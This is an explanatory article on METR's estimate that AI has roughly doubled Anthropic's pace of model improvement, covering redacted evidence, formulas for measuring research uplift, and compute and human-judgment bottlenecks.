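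METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding models from other developers lowers the estimate to 1.4.

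METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the 80% refers to the added speed, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one. METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, but thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. The old rate may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent one look faster.

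Anthropic had the right to remove any information that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The missing material includes METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, meaning how much training methods have improved. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR disclosed that it had relied on evidence it couldn't publish, but readers can't check how it weighed that evidence.

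An earlier case shows why the redactions could matter. In August, Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The public statement was accurate but suggested a smaller speedup than the private figures did.

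The estimate is the best available evidence that AI is speeding up research at a leading company. But it is partly circular as a check on benchmarks, because METR measured the company's progress mostly by benchmark scores. A company could get twice as fast at raising those scores without getting twice as fast at improving models at open-ended work. METR has too few judgment tasks of its own to show whether that has happened.

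The result also surprised people who follow the tests closely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Some forecasters seem to have underestimated how much AI would help, whereas developers in 2025 had overestimated it.

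### If half the work becomes ten times faster

Strong results on individual tasks can produce modest overall gains because some of the work stays slow. If AI makes a fraction f of the work s times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

If AI makes half the work ten times faster, the overall speedup is 1 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. A project that took 100 days now takes 55, and 50 of those go to the half that AI didn't speed up. Even if AI did its half instantly, the project would only be twice as fast. If AI instead made 80% of the work ten times faster, the speedup would be about 3.6. Extending AI to new kinds of work can therefore matter more than making it faster at what it already does.

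This calculation assumes that people keep doing the same work in the same proportions, but in practice they do more of whatever now takes less time. METR (2026) therefore distinguishes three measures of uplift: uplift on the tasks people did before they had AI, uplift on the tasks they do now that they have it, and the gain in the value of their work. METR expects the third to lie between the other two.

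A simple economic model shows how much the three can differ. It assumes that researchers continue to spend half their time on AI-assisted work and half on other work, and that each doubling of the AI-assisted work multiplies the total value by √2 if the other work is unchanged.

| Measure of uplift | Formula | Half the work ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s) | 1.8 |
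| Value | s^f | 3.2 |
| New tasks | (1 − f) + f × s | 5.5 |

The last figure is high because it counts everything that researchers now do with AI as if they would otherwise have done it by hand. A researcher might have an agent draw fifty charts for a meeting, when without AI they would have drawn three. The figure counts the time to draw all fifty by hand as time saved, but the meeting may be only slightly better. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, call such tasks "Cadillac tasks". Surveys that ask only how much time AI saved can easily pick up the wrong measure.

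Anthropic's code output has the same ambiguity. *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, and says this almost certainly overstates their gain in productivity. In the model above, eight times as much code would double the value of engineers' work if coding took a third of their time, since the cube root of eight is two. METR's *Notes* summarizes an argument by Thomas Kwa that, on standard economic assumptions, the figure implies an uplift of more than 2 for individual researchers.

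Claims of larger gains need a precise definition. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a fourfold gain in the fullest sense means that AI is as useful to Anthropic as having its technical staff work four hours for every hour they work now, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. The post describes a gain of that size as very unlikely. Even a real fourfold gain in labor would not make research four times as fast if experiments had to wait for processors.

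### People can keep the open-ended parts

Agents can speed up research without handling open-ended work, because people can keep doing that part. The rejected papers in the shadow evaluations therefore don't necessarily mean that AI is of little use to researchers. At OpenAI, high-level planning is still a tiny share of what agents produce. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, but it estimates that Anthropic's progress has doubled, mostly because of AI.

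Faster experiments can make up for some lack of judgment. Suppose a researcher spends two hours thinking of each idea and 18 hours testing it, and one idea in ten works. Each success then takes 200 hours on average. If agents make the testing ten times faster, each success takes 38 hours, although the researcher's ideas are no better. Doubling the share of ideas that work, with no help from agents, would only reduce the time to 100 hours.

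But this works only if experiments take mostly human labor. If each experiment needs 1,000 hours of processor time, ten need 10,000, however quickly an agent writes the code. OpenAI's researchers ran a record number of experiments in August, but the company points out that its computing power had also grown a lot. When processors are scarce, researchers need to choose better experiments, which takes judgment. Agents may be starting to help with that too, since Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power more efficiently than the best human experts on Sherburn's fixed research problems.

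People also have to keep up with what the agents produce. In the example, thinking of ideas took a tenth of the researcher's time before agents sped up the testing and just over half afterward. Better coding agents could at most roughly double the researcher's speed again. OpenAI likewise expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. Anthropic redacted the details of the analysis, so outsiders can't tell whether METR expects agents to take over more of the judgment or thinks people can supply enough of it.
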